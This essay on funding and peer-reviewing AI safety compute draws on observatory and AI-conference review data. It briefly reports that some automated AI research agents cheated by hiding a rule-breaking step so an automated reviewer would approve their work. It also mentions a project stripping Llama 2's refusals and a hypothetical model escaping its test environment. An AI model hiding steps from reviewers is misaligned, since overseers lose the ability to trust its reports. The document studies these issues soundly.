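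A government could also pay for safety compute directly. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a US government centre for testing AI could contract with companies to subsidise compute for their alignment teams. The contract would need to state how much safety compute the company already provides. Otherwise, the company could accept 5 million subsidised chip-hours and withdraw 5 million of its own, leaving its alignment team with no more compute than before.

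### Keeping the share on paper only

A host could deliver every promised chip-hour and still make the floor nearly useless, most easily by leaving the director free to overrule the allocation. STScI's director can overrule the allocation of JWST's time but has no rival project to favour, whereas the director of an AI facility may also be responsible for the next big training run. The charter could still let the director refuse a dangerous or unworkable safety project, but that project's hours should go to the next safety project on the list and never to a capability team.

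Queue priority is easier to overlook. Suppose an alignment team has an award of 240,000 chip-hours for 12 experiments, each using 1,000 chips for 20 hours, and the result of each one determines the design of the next. If each job waits a day in the queue, the team finishes in 22 days. If each waits ten days, the team needs 130. The annual total of chip-hours would be the same in both cases, so the charter needs to guarantee safety jobs a maximum waiting time, or at least the same priority as the host's own research.

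The host could also give safety teams time only when demand for its chips is low. It might give them almost nothing for nine months and then the whole machine for three, which would average 25% over the year. Measuring the share every month would prevent most of this. The charter should also specify how many chips a safety team can use at once, because a thousand separate hours on single chips can't replace one hour on a thousand chips working together.

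Emergencies are a harder case because some are genuine. A host might need every available chip to investigate a model that has escaped its test environment, or a government might need the facility during an epidemic. Observatories interrupt their schedules for sudden events such as supernovae, and normally reschedule the work they displace. An AI host should likewise have to reschedule any safety research it displaces, and should take chips from its capability programme first.

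Interruptions can make the safety share look bigger. A long training run saves its progress at intervals, and stopping it loses any work done since the last save. Suppose a 20,000-chip-hour run saves every 5,000 chip-hours, and the host stops it three times just before a save. The team has to repeat nearly 15,000 chip-hours of work. The facility would record almost 35,000 chip-hours of safety research, although the team got only 20,000 chip-hours' worth of results. Wasted hours should count against the host's share, and so should the extra time the team spends waiting.

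### Logs, audits and appeals

Researchers can't enforce any of these terms without records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of everything it runs, including the type of work, user, model, data and chip-hours, and publish the totals. A shared facility could publish more, because its users would already have agreed to its rules. For each safety award, it could list the hours promised and delivered, the average wait and the number of interruptions, while keeping details of the experiments private.

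AI companies have only begun to keep such records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan adds that this estimate relied on best-effort labels and covered only that week. The percentage also depends on which total is used. If research took 73% of all Anthropic's compute, safety's share of all compute would be about 4.4%. A charter that promised 25% without specifying whether it meant research compute or all compute would probably lead to disputes.

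A host could cheat by mislabeling its work, so an outsider has to check its records. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to fool when a company has a strong reason to cheat, but they argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the total, a host that reported a 25% share could be delivering 19%, a serious shortfall that still leaves most of the floor in place, while a host that reported 5% could be delivering nothing. A small floor would therefore need more precise auditing than a large one.

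Proposals differ on whether any of this should be compulsory. The AI Futures Project wants the government to back auditors with penalties. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish breakdowns of their compute but advise against a law requiring it. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and data, so they can verify its safety practices and monitor measures such as its compute split. Voluntary access could reveal a lot, but a company can withdraw it when the findings become embarrassing. A shared facility could write access for auditors into its charter from the start and have its funders appoint and pay the auditors.

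Auditors also need a number to check against. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which provides for independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. As Gan points out, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research, so an auditor could approve a company that gave safety research almost none.

A team that doesn't get its hours also needs somewhere to appeal. The APS leaves appeals to its deputy director, but a senior manager at an AI host could hardly be neutral about whether the host had taken a safety team's chips. An outside panel could decide within two weeks and order the host to give back the missing hours from its capability programme, plus extra hours for the delay. The host would then lose more hours than it had taken, whereas OpenAI faced no stated penalty for refusing its team's requests.

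Many researchers would still hesitate to complain. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and an outside alignment team could fear losing access to the only model it can study. The auditors should therefore be able to open a case whenever the logs show a shortfall, without waiting for the team to complain.

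## What counts as safety research

Under the 25% floor in the earlier example, a capability team could improve its odds of getting chip-hours about sixfold by persuading the host to call its work safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) uses its title term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety, and names grant applications as one source of the practice. Few teams would have to lie, because a lot of research makes models both safer and more capable.

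The host needs a way to decide which proposals may use the floor. It could ask what the researchers intend, which field the work belongs to, or how much the results would also raise capability.

### Purpose, topic and effect

Researchers can usually say what they are trying to do, so purpose is the easiest test of safety research to apply, but it is a poor basis for allocating compute. Every team will write a good statement of purpose when millions of chip-hours depend on it. A commenter on *Defining alignment research*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, proposes defining alignment research as work whose main goal is to find out how to make AI systems aligned. Ngo replies that great breakthroughs often come from curiosity. He thinks Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), has done more for alignment than almost anyone, but he can't tell whether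 alignment is 10% or 90% of Olah's motivation. The test can also admit too much, since someone who trains a frontier model to study its alignment would qualify. Even the commenter agrees that funders shouldn't judge proposals by intentions.

A list of topics is harder to evade. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research trends, counts safety papers using the definition in its *How we define AI safety tools*. The definition includes robustness, explainability, monitoring and alignment with human intentions, but excludes work on making AI systems more accurate or efficient in general. Safety must be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated paper isn't enough.

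But lists of what counts as safety research differ. The *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* for the US NAIRR Pilot's safety-only call include improving the accuracy of models among the eligible aims. ETO excludes the use of AI to detect cyber intrusions, while the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists a project on detecting Android malware among those it has supported (*Compute Cluster*). A host could start from the priorities in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which was drawn up with comments from more than 100 conference participants, some from the leading AI companies. Its list covers research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", but capability teams would still look for a heading that fitted their work.

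The effect test best matches the purpose of a safety floor, but nobody knows the effect of research that hasn't happened yet. Ngo points out that great research often connects fields in ways that become apparent only during the work. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is very hard are more likely to consider most existing work useless or harmful.

Ren and colleagues tried to replace this argument with measurement. They combined each of 26 chat models' scores on 12 ability tests into a single capability score, then checked whether the models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on tests labelled as safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test. The correlation was 82% for a test of moral knowledge, −31% for resistance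 to human-written jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards), and −67% for resistance to telling users what they want to hear. Around half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability.

These figures come from models available in 2024, and a host would have to update them. They could help the host reject a proposal that promises only a higher score on a test that any bigger model would pass. They are less useful for judging one project's effect, because a team might improve a model's score on such a test without making it more capable in general. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability, which had no well-established tests.

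### Four hard cases

The table shows how each test would probably treat four kinds of research. The last column applies the rules of CAIS's cluster.

| | Purpose | Topic | Effect | CAIS's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Depends on the team | In | Out if it mainly makes answers more useful | In for resisting attacks, out for general helpfulness |
| Interpretability that also speeds up training | Depends on the team | In | Often unknown until years later | In, unless the proposal promises better general performance |
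| Tests that draw out dangerous abilities | In | In | Depends on the technique | Probably in |
| AI systems that do alignment research | In | In | Out if they could also do capability research | In for using them, out for making them better researchers |

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. The first model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Alignment researchers developed the method to make models do what people want, and companies used it to turn models into popular chatbots. Critics say that it sped up the race between those companies, while defenders reply that simpler training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well. Ren and colleagues' results support the critics' view that satisfying human preferences overlaps with capability. Scores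 on a test of how well chatbots satisfy those preferences had a 79% correlation with capability, while ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 68% on average.

Interpretability research can help others improve capabilities even when the researchers have no such goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes early successes in using findings about models' internals to improve training. Some researchers have used a model's attention, the mechanism that controls which parts of a text it draws on, to help decide what to reward. A committee that had approved the original interpretability work as safety research would have been unlikely to foresee this use.

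Tests for dangerous abilities have to get the best performance out of a model. If testers want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a failed attempt proves little unless they have tried good prompts, extra tools and perhaps further training. Song and colleagues list the assessment of dangerous capabilities as a separate research area, so this work easily passes the topic test. The effect test is harder to apply, because a technique that improves a model's performance on dangerous biology may also improve it on ordinary chemistry. A host could ask whether the project would create a new ability or reveal one that a determined user could already reach.

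AI systems that do alignment research are probably the hardest case. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five AI agents one problem at a time, such as deception. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour on one chip. It then looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each test, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

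(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A method that raised the rate of honest answers from 60% to 80% would score 0.5. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

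This is safety research by purpose and by topic. But an agent that can search for ways to reduce deception can probably search for ways to improve a model's mathematics if someone changes the target. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability, but a method that greatly increased it would have passed. A host that applied the effect test would have to check for both losses and gains.

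*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a longer-term plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next, more capable one. A host could then argue that training every new generation is part of alignment research and count the compute it uses towards the floor.

### Rules for a safety cluster

CAIS judges projects by both their topic and their effect. Users may work only on machine-learning safety projects that its staff have approved in advance. The rules exclude work that improves general capabilities, even if it also improves safety as a result. CAIS's examples of general capabilities are accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making a series of decisions in typical environments. It especially wants to support work on transparency and on language models' resistance to attacks.

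Under this rule, a project that used human feedback to make a chatbot more helpful would be out of scope, but one that used it to make the chatbot resist jailbreaks would fit well. Interpretability research counts as transparency work, but a team that mentioned that its findings might also make training faster could be denied an award. The rule therefore gives applicants a reason not to disclose such uses.

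CAIS has supported work close to the dangerous-abilities case. One project on its list spent a few hundred dollars to cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2 model on harmful requests to below 1%. Under CAIS's rules, a team could use an existing AI agent to research ways to reduce deception. It couldn't train a better agent, because that would mean improving the agent's reasoning and decision-making, which CAIS excludes.

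Lead researchers must report their progress at up to three review points a year, and anyone who uses the cluster for work outside the approved directions faces suspension. CAIS currently accepts new outside applicants only if they have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that has already screened them. These rules work for a charity that has little reason to stretch the definition of safety. A frontier AI host could impose them on visitors, but it would be unlikely to suspend its own access if its staff recorded a capability project as safety research.

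### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because companies know much more about their own research and most of it will be a mixture of the two. Its publication rule avoids the distinction by covering all code and results from the compute that counts towards a company's safety minimum. If a company used a million chip-hours of that compute to find a faster way of training models, it would pay for all of the work and its competitors would get the method for free. The company would do better to run that project on its capability budget.

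Companies could get prior approval to withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could also ask outside auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that companies published any capability progress.

The AI Futures Project itself raises the objection that safety researchers might avoid using the code behind their company's products, because the company doesn't want competitors to see it. They could test a monitoring method on a simplified model and never learn whether it works on the one customers use. Redactions would make more realistic experiments possible, but the company could use each redaction to hide something useful.

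Publication also doesn't prevent capability gains. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as giving capability research another 5% of all compute. Since its plan leaves only 5% for capability research, this spillover would double the effective amount. Nobody has measured the spillover, and it could be much lower or higher.

A requirement to publish would be even weaker at a shared facility with many academic users. An academic group that discovers a faster training method usually wants to publish it, and synchrotrons already give free time to researchers who publish. The requirement would therefore not stop capability researchers from applying for compute reserved for safety research, and the host would still have to decide which projects qualified.

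Some findings would be too dangerous to publish in full, as under publish-or-pay. Successful alignment can be dangerous too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in fine detail could help malicious users as well as careful developers. It recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk. An assessment before the work starts would be more useful to a host, because the host could then plan how to keep the results secure.

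The auditors could redact a dangerous result, but they also have to make sure that capability progress is made public. These instructions might conflict, because a better technique for drawing out a model's abilities can be both a capability advance and a hazard. One solution would be to let the team withhold the result from the public only if the host's capability researchers couldn't see it either, so that the host would gain no private advantage from the secrecy.

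Companies may also avoid research that would embarrass them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* would have companies publish almost all AI research, not only safety work. The group worries about "safety theater", in which companies avoid tests for misbehaviour because they can't hide the results.

Secrecy may protect less than companies hope. The group's very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if nearly all research were public, and 47% would leak even if researchers worked inside a security boundary and auditors released only redacted reports. The figure would fall to 14% if researchers couldn't leave the site or send information out, conditions few alignment researchers would accept.

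As an alternative to publication, the AI Futures Project suggests having auditors verify that the compute goes to safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its best models, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly. This brings back the problem of deciding what counts as safety research. It also requires a difficult forecast, because an interpretability finding might be worth nothing to the company this year and a lot after its next change in training methods.

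### Who should draw the line

The host's managers know the most about a project, including whether the capability teams want its results. They also have the most to gain from misclassifying it, since calling a training run safety research would help meet the floor without giving anything up. A regulator has less reason to cheat, but depends on what the host discloses and may not employ anyone who can tell a monitoring method from a training recipe.

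A review committee could be both expert and independent if most of its members work outside the host organization. It should include some capability researchers, because they may notice sooner than alignment researchers that a proposal would speed up training. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* makes a similar case for letting AI companies audit one another, because each has a reason to report a competitor's violations. These capability researchers could also benefit from the ideas they read, so the host would need strict rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

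Committees have biases. Ren and colleagues argue that people often accept work as safety research because a well-known safety researcher or team produced it. A panel of pessimists might also exclude every project that uses human feedback, while a different panel would admit most of them. The host could reduce this inconsistency by publishing past decisions, with reasons, and asking later panels to follow them or explain why not.

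Reviewers could learn more from an experiment's design than from guesses about motives or distant effects. Ngo recommends favouring research on models' worst behaviour, and research that tries to understand their thinking as well as what they do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a related distinction between most AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, and alignment research, which has to demonstrate what nobody can make it do. A project to find the rare conversations in which a chatbot deceives the people rating it would pass this test, but a project to raise the chatbot's average rating would not, even though both use human feedback.

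The committee sees only a plan, so someone must also check what the team runs. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their agents' runs and found cheating in 2.4%. Some agents had hidden a step that broke the rules so that an automated reviewer would approve their method. Human applicants could also hide such steps to get chip-hours. At review points like CAIS's, the host's auditors could compare a project's code and logs with the approved proposal and refer any major change back to the committee.

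A committee can also split a mixed proposal. Suppose a team asks for 400,000 chip-hours: 300,000 to train a better research agent and 100,000 to test whether its methods reduce deception. The committee could count the 100,000 toward the safety floor and require the team to compete with capability projects for the other 300,000. A manager who had to meet the floor would have a strong incentive to count all 400,000 toward it, and a regulator who checked only yearly totals wouldn't notice.

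## How well peers choose between proposals

Once a committee has decided which proposals count as safety research, it must choose which ones get chip-hours. The case for copying observatories' peer review assumes that peers can make this choice well. Observatories and AI conferences have tested how often two groups of reviewers make the same choices, and the groups agree less often than most applicants would hope.

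### Agreement between reviewers

ESO's panel members grade proposals alone before they meet, so their first opinions can be compared. In *Peer-review under review*, Patat (2018) examined eight years of these grades, covering about 15,000 proposals and 527 reviewers. When one reviewer placed a proposal in the top quarter, another member of the same panel also placed it there 34% of the time and placed it in the bottom quarter 18% of the time. Random ranking would give 25% for each.

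Averaging several reviewers' grades helps. Patat split the six-member panels into groups of three and compared their rankings, then used a model to estimate how far two full panels would agree before meeting:

| Who is compared | Agreement on the top quarter | On each middle quarter | On the bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two reviewers | 34% | 26–27% | 36% |
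| Two groups of three | 43% | 29–30% | 46% |
| Two panels of six (model) | 55% | 33% | 55% |

The model assumes that every proposal has a true grade, which is the average that a very large number of reviewers would give it. When a proposal's true grade is in the top quarter, a panel of six places it in the top quarter 64% of the time and in the bottom quarter only about 1% of the time. The model can't detect a mistake that most astronomers share, because it defines the true grade as their average opinion.

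Real panels seem to agree about as often as the model predicts. Reid (2014) reports in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* that in the few cases where different Hubble panels ranked the same proposals, 50–60% of their final choices matched.

Distributed review by the other applicants is about as noisy as review by panel members working alone. In 2018, ESO tried it alongside the regular panels for Period 103. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, in which 172 volunteers each submitted one proposal and eight other volunteers reviewed each proposal. When the team split the reviews of each proposal into groups of three, the groups agreed on about 40% of the top quarter, similar to what Patat found for panel members working alone. The two systems could still have chosen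 different proposals despite being equally consistent internally, and the volunteers had no reason to cheat because their reviews didn't affect who got telescope time.

ALMA's applicants have telescope time at stake. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) analysed 13 rounds and more than 20,000 proposals in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*. Under distributed review, 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from their ten reviewers, compared with about 41% expected from random ranking. When two reviewers had read the same pair of proposals, they put them in the same order 56–57% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Members of ALMA's old panels agreed no more often before they met, but after discussion they agreed on 63–71% of pairs.

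### Two committees for the same papers

Discussion makes the members of one panel agree more, but a second panel might discuss the same proposals and choose different ones. NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, has twice tested this by having two independent committees review the same random tenth of its papers.

In 2014, the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) later estimated that, after correcting for strict and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about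 23% of them, compared with 35% if they had chosen at random, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The two 2021 committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion barely brought them closer. They were even less consistent about possible harm. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. An AI host would be unwise to rely on its scientific reviewers to notice dangerous experiments.

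Discussion could even make selection worse. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied ICLR, another large AI conference, where reviewers who start out below the others often raise their scores. They simulated these changes with reviewers who learned nothing new about the papers. In the simulation for 2025, the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61% to 58%. This is a reason to distrust agreement as a measure of success. It isn't a reason to stop holding discussions, because the simulation leaves out real authors' ability to point out a reviewer's mistake.

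It is less clear whether peer review at AI conferences is getting worse. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that new reviewers would have accepted 56% of ICLR's accepted papers again in 2023, but only 47% in 2027. Most of the final year's drop came from using fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale, which left 21% of the simulated papers tied at the cutoff. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used ICLR's final scores from 2017 to 2025 instead of its first-round scores and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no reliable trend. Both results could be right, because Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores through 2025. A host that expects more proposals each year can at least avoid reducing the number of reviews per proposal and coarsening the rating scale, as ICLR did in 2027.

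These experiments are the closest evidence for AI research, but the reviewers in them judged finished papers. Reviewing a compute proposal is probably harder because the results don't exist yet.

### Bias, before and after anonymity

Random errors hurt all applicants alike in the long run, while bias keeps hurting the same people. Reid counted 9,410 Hubble proposals from ten rounds between 2001 and 2012, when reviewers could see the applicants' names. Proposals led by men succeeded 23.5% of the time and those led by women 18.1%, and men did better in every round. If women had succeeded at the men's rate, they would have won about 105 more awards.

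In the last two of those rounds, most of the gap between men's and women's success rates appeared after the panels started talking. Reviewers working alone eliminated 37% of men's proposals and 39% of women's. Of the proposals that reached discussion, about 34% of men's and 29% of women's won time. The gap was smaller among people who had finished their doctorates since 2000, so seniority may explain part of it, and the figures don't prove that reviewers were reacting to names.

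After STScI hid the names in 2018, the Hubble gap fell from about five percentage points to about one, according to Physics Today. The timing suggests that anonymity helped, but the comparison is between different years, with different applicants and reviewers. Reid also describes earlier changes to the proposal form and to reviewers' training that may have contributed.

The rise in student-led JWST awards, from 1–2% to 12%, is harder to interpret because these are shares of awards, not success rates, and could rise just because more students applied. JWST also has almost no earlier record for comparison, because it launched only in December 2021, the year STScI extended anonymous review to it. The same caution applies to the many first-time leaders in Cycle 5.

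ALMA made its changes in stages, which makes their effects easier to separate. In 2019, it kept its panels but shuffled the list of names so that reviewers couldn't see who led each team. The most experienced applicants, who had applied in every round, lost some of their advantage that year, two years before distributed review became the norm. Carpenter and Corvillón therefore think anonymity is a more likely cause than distributed review. First-time applicants still get the worst ranks even when proposals don't include names, probably because writing a good proposal takes practice. A new alignment group would benefit from anonymity, but might benefit more from seeing a few successful proposals.

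### Scores and later results

To test whether reviewers who disagree with one another can still, on average, pick the work that turns out to matter, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

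The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow range. Researchers could also improve rejected papers before publishing them elsewhere. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgement predicted the citations of accepted papers better than the scores they gave, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers are easier both to judge and to cite.

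Carpenter and Corvillón didn't test whether highly ranked ALMA proposals led to better science. For alignment research, it is unclear even how to test this. A method for controlling AI systems matters if it works on future models, but researchers may cite it heavily because it improves today's chatbots. A host could ask reviewers to predict results that the experiment will check, such as whether a safeguard will survive further training. After several rounds, the host would know whose predictions were accurate, though a reviewer who forecasts results well might still be a poor judge of which results matter.

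### Risky proposals

Patat mentions an old complaint that peer review favours mainstream research and stifles new ideas. Some applicants write their proposals as though this were true. The astronomer Burçin Mutlu-Pakdil told Physics Today that a proposal has to convince the observatory "that there is no risk", and that the result will matter whether or not it matches expectations. It is good advice to design any experiment so that its result matters either way, but requiring that there be no risk would rule out a project with a one-in-ten chance of finding a way to detect deception.

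Averaging works against controversial proposals too. Suppose ten reviewers all rank one proposal third. Another proposal gets five first places and five sixth places, so its average is 3.5, or 3.2 after ALMA discards the worst rank, and it loses to the proposal that nobody ranked first. Committees don't seem to add much of a further penalty. In Huang's data, papers that divided their reviewers did slightly worse than others with the same average score, but an extra point of spread hurt a paper only as much as lowering its average by 0.04 points.

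At ALMA, the top 15% of proposals covered about 87% of the science topics that applicants had submitted, under both panels and distributed review. This is some reassurance about breadth, but an unusual idea and a routine one can share a topic, and Carpenter and Corvillón note that they can't tell from their method whether high-risk work suffers.

The charge of conservatism is therefore plausible but unproven. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and deciding in advance how to combine the scores. An AI host could then set aside some hours for original proposals that reviewers disagree about, instead of rejecting them for their low average scores.

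### Rival programmes in a small field

Astronomers who prefer galaxies to planets can usually still recognise a good measurement of a planet, but alignment researchers sometimes think a rival line of work would be useless even if it succeeded. Suppose interpretability researchers and people who study training methods each grade their own side's proposals 2.0 on ESO's scale, where 1 is best, and the other side's 3.0. A panel of four interpretability researchers and two training researchers would give interpretability proposals an average of 2.33 and training proposals 2.67. If a training researcher replaced one of the interpretability researchers, both averages would be 2.5.

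That gap of a third of a grade is large enough to move an average proposal past roughly a quarter of its competitors in Patat's data. Adding reviewers wouldn't remove the gap, because a panel of 60 with the same two-to-one split would produce the same averages. The "true grade" in a divided field therefore depends partly on how many people each side has hired.

A host could limit the problem by first dividing the safety floor between research programmes, as JWST divides hours between subjects, so that each panel compares similar proposals. Someone would still have to decide which programmes get a panel. If established groups decided, they could shut out a new approach before anyone read a proposal for it.

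Conflicts of interest further reduce the choice of reviewers. Suppose 40 alignment teams apply and each supplies one reviewer. If a typical team has close ties to 12 of the others, 27 reviewers remain for its proposal. If a third of those know the topic, only nine are left, fewer than the ten ALMA uses for each proposal. Geodesic's advisers and sponsor, for example, work at three leading AI companies and AISI. Excluding everyone at those four organisations would remove many of the people best able to judge its work, but without any exclusions its own advisers could vote for it.

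Bringing in reviewers from neighbouring fields might help. In an ALMA survey, 228 reviewers rated other people's comments without knowing who wrote them. They rated 54% as high quality and 10% as low, with little difference between students and senior astronomers or between experts and non-experts. But in the Period 103 experiment, non-experts and graduate students rarely wrote comments that applicants found very helpful. A statistician or security researcher could probably spot a flawed alignment experiment, but would be less able to judge whether a sound one was worth a million chip-hours.

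### How reviewers can game the system

ALMA's rule of discarding the worst rank stops a single reviewer from marking down a rival's proposal. Suppose ten reviewers would all honestly rank a proposal third. If one dishonestly ranks it tenth, its average worsens from 3.0 to 3.7, but discarding the worst rank brings it back to 3.0. If two rank it tenth, the average is still about 3.8 after the discard. The rule also doesn't prevent favours, since a friend who ranks the proposal first still improves its average to 2.8.

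Favours are easier to arrange if reviewers can influence which proposals they get. Physics Today mentions collusion rings, groups of researchers who manoeuvre to review one another's work. In 2021, ALMA matched reviewers to proposals by keyword, so a dishonest reviewer could have listed a friend's topics. Since 2023, the software has inferred reviewers' expertise from their current and past proposals, which should be harder to fake.

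A reviewer could also try to avoid an unwanted proposal by declaring a conflict of interest. In 2021, ALMA's reviewers declared 251 conflicts, and staff accepted 192, according to Donovan Meyer and colleagues. Staff made the reviewers assess the other 59 proposals and found no tendency to rank them unusually high or low.

ALMA's scientific advisory committee wants reviewers to be more accountable to one another (Sagawa 2026, *ASAC March 2026 Report*). It praises Carpenter and Corvillón's study and recommends making the second stage of review compulsory. So far, reviewers have changed only 6.5% of their ranks at that stage. The committee also suggests letting reviewers reply anonymously to one another's comments, so someone who had read the same proposal could challenge a careless or dishonest review. If 10% of reviews are poor, a team that receives ten has about a 65% chance of getting at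 least one poor one.

The committee would also like ALMA to document that no two sets of proposals have more than three in common. This limits the damage two reviewers could do by colluding. In a call with only 40 proposals, it would be harder to keep the overlap between sets of ten that small.

Hubble has dealt with the incentive more directly by running two or three panels on the same subject, so that a panel member's proposal can go to a panel they don't sit on. An AI host could split the 40 alignment teams into two groups, each with its own chip-hours, and have each group review the other's proposals. Nobody could then gain hours by marking a proposal down. Each proposal would have only 20 possible reviewers, though, minus any the host excluded for a conflict of interest.

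Reviewers at ALMA don't seem to be gaming the rankings widely. The ranks they give proposals vary almost exactly as much as in a simulation based on the grades that the old panels gave before discussion, and widespread sabotage would probably have increased the variation. A ring of four colluding reviewers wouldn't show up in data from a thousand reviewers, but it would make up a tenth of a pool of 40 alignment reviewers.

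### When rejecting weak proposals is enough

A committee may not have to rank good proposals accurately if it can reliably reject bad ones, which seems to be easier. Patat's groups of three agreed on 30% of the worst tenth of proposals and 22% of the best tenth, compared with the 10% expected from random ranking. This fits what Cortes and Lawrence found with citations. Still, in Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, 22% of accepted papers came from the bottom half.

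Whether this is enough depends on how many proposals the host has to turn away. Beygelzimer and colleagues used the NeurIPS committees' notes on borderline papers to estimate what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective:

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (only papers chosen for special presentation) | 89% | 97% |
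| 16% | 63% | 84% |
| 23% (actual) | 51% | 77% |
| 34% | 43% | 66% |

The 3% row exaggerates the problem a little, because the committees also chose those papers for their broad appeal. Still, choices become more arbitrary as places become scarcer. At JWST's level of demand, rejecting the few per cent of proposals that De Becker considers weak would barely shorten the list. Reviewers would still mostly be choosing between good proposals, where they are least reliable and a lottery might do nearly as well.

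A large safety floor makes the committee's job much easier. With a 25% floor, the committee in the earlier example would have to turn down three-eighths of the time that safety teams requested, compared with seven-eighths without a floor. The size of the floor the host sets could therefore affect the quality of selection more than adding reviewers would.

Alignment reviewers would also have to agree on what makes a proposal weak. People from rival programmes can probably agree that an experiment has no proper comparison, or that its results couldn't support the team's conclusion, but they are much less likely to agree that a whole line of research is hopeless. A host could tell its panels to reject proposals for flaws in the experiment but not for the line of research they pursue, and then fund as many of the rest as the floor allows.

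## Whether review can keep pace with AI research

Approval does an alignment team little good if a newer model has replaced the one it wanted to study by the time the team gets its chip-hours. At an observatory, work can start as soon as a month after a proposal is submitted, but at JWST it takes nine months.

### JWST's calendar and the pace of AI

STScI (2026) released the call for JWST's Cycle 6 on 20 July 2026, with a deadline of 30 September. Reviewers get the proposals in early November, the committee meets from 1 to 11 February 2027, and teams hear the results in mid to late March. Observations start on 1 July 2027, more than three months after the results. Reviewers spend well under an hour on each proposal, so judging takes up little of this time.

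Researchers with a new idea also have to wait for a deadline. If ideas arrive evenly through the year and STScI keeps the same calendar, the average wait is six months for a deadline and another nine for the telescope. A team that thinks of an experiment on 1 October 2026 can't start it before July 2028.

An AI model may be obsolete by 2028, while a galaxy will look the same. For *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) collected AI-written research plans between June and September 2025, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Around mid-2026, they had ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the plans. They describe the models that wrote the plans as already outdated. The gap between collecting the plans and grading them was about as long as JWST's turnaround.

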